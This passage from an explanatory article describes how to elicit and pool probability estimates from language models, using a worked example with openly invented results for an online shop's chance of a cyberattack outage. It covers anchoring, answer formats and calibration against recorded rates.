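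A single very low answer can sharply reduce the geometric mean. If three answers are 1%, 1% and 0.0001%, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point, the geometric mean is about 0.05%, roughly a twentieth of what it would be if all three were 1%. An answer of 0% reduces it to zero, although on a whole-percent scale 0% may only mean "less than half a percent". The median avoids both problems when there are at least three answers. With only two, it is the same as the ordinary average.

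Questions with several possible outcomes offer another check, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Jhang asked four models about three outcomes, exactly one of which had to be true. When the prompt required the answers to add up to 100%, the average error was 8.67 points. When a program rescaled the answers afterwards instead, the error was 7.40 points. Asking about each outcome in a separate conversation and then rescaling gave 6.96, not significantly better than asking about them together. Neither change made the models significantly better at picking the most likely outcome.

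### A protocol for one risk question

Suppose an online shop wants to know the chance that a cyberattack will stop it from taking orders next year. The table lists the steps it could follow and the evidence for each. No published test seems to cover the whole procedure.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the quantity and the referent | Reasoned; not tested as a remedy |
| 2. Remove stray numbers and state both complementary rates | Stating both rates tested on advice; removing numbers reasoned |
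| 3. Choose scales that can hold the plausible range | Scale effects tested in people; benefit for models reasoned |
| 4. Vary the format and the sample figure | Tested as a way to detect distortion, not to remove it |
| 5. Convert and pool the answers | Conversion is arithmetic; the choice of pooling rule is reasoned |
| 6. Report the spread | Reasoned; disagreement was a poor warning of errors in easy arithmetic |
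| 7. Calibrate on questions with known answers | Tested on models' success forecasts and ranges, not on rare disasters |

The question should define the event precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it had happened. In a question about an online shop, "stop it from taking orders" could become "prevent all online orders for at least 24 hours in a row between 1 January and 31 December 2027". The prompt should also describe the shop's size, systems and past incidents, so that the estimate is for that shop rather than a typical one. Anyone who tells the model that 3% of similar shops had such an outage last year should add that 97% did not.

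The plausible range might run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Whole percentages can't express values below 1%, so the shop asks for the number in three formats: a percentage with decimals, "1 in N", and the number of cases among 100,000 identical shops. Each format has three answer templates, one with letters in place of the number, one with a sample answer equal to 0.1%, and one with a sample answer equal to 10%. Asking all nine versions ten times, in separate conversations and random order, produces 90 replies. The random order prevents a change in the model during the test from affecting only one version.

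The table shows invented results, using the median of the ten replies for each version.

| Format | Letters | Sample answer of 0.1% | Sample answer of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 in N | 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 1 in 250 (0.4%) | 1 in 160 (0.6%) |
| Cases in 100,000 | 800 (0.8%) | 700 (0.7%) | 900 (0.9%) |

The central estimate comes from the column with letters, because those prompts contain no sample number. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.93%, compared with an ordinary average of 1.1%. In the other two columns, sample answers that differ by a factor of 100 change the percentage-format answer by a factor of 1.67, a log anchoring index of about 0.11. The format matters more here, since the percentage answer is four times the "1 in N" answer. The shop would therefore report about 0.9%, with answers from 0.4% to 2.5% depending on how it asked.

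That spread doesn't show how far the estimate may be from the truth, because every format could be wrong in the same direction. To check this, the shop gives the model the same versions of the prompt for about 60 rates that the shop can look up but the model is unlikely to have memorised, such as how often firms in other industries had outages in a given year. Recorded rates work better than single events, because if 60 events each have a 1% chance, usually at most one of them will happen.

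For each rate, the shop divides the model's odds by the recorded odds. Suppose these ratios have a geometric mean of 2, and the middle 80% lie between 0.5 and 8. The model's odds are then typically twice the recorded odds, so halving them lowers the estimate from 0.93% to about 0.47%. Dividing the original odds by 8 and by 0.5 gives a range from about 0.12% to 1.8%. This range reflects the model's past errors as well as its sensitivity to format.

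This correction requires questions with known answers that resemble the new one, so they should come from the same subject and cover similarly small probabilities.
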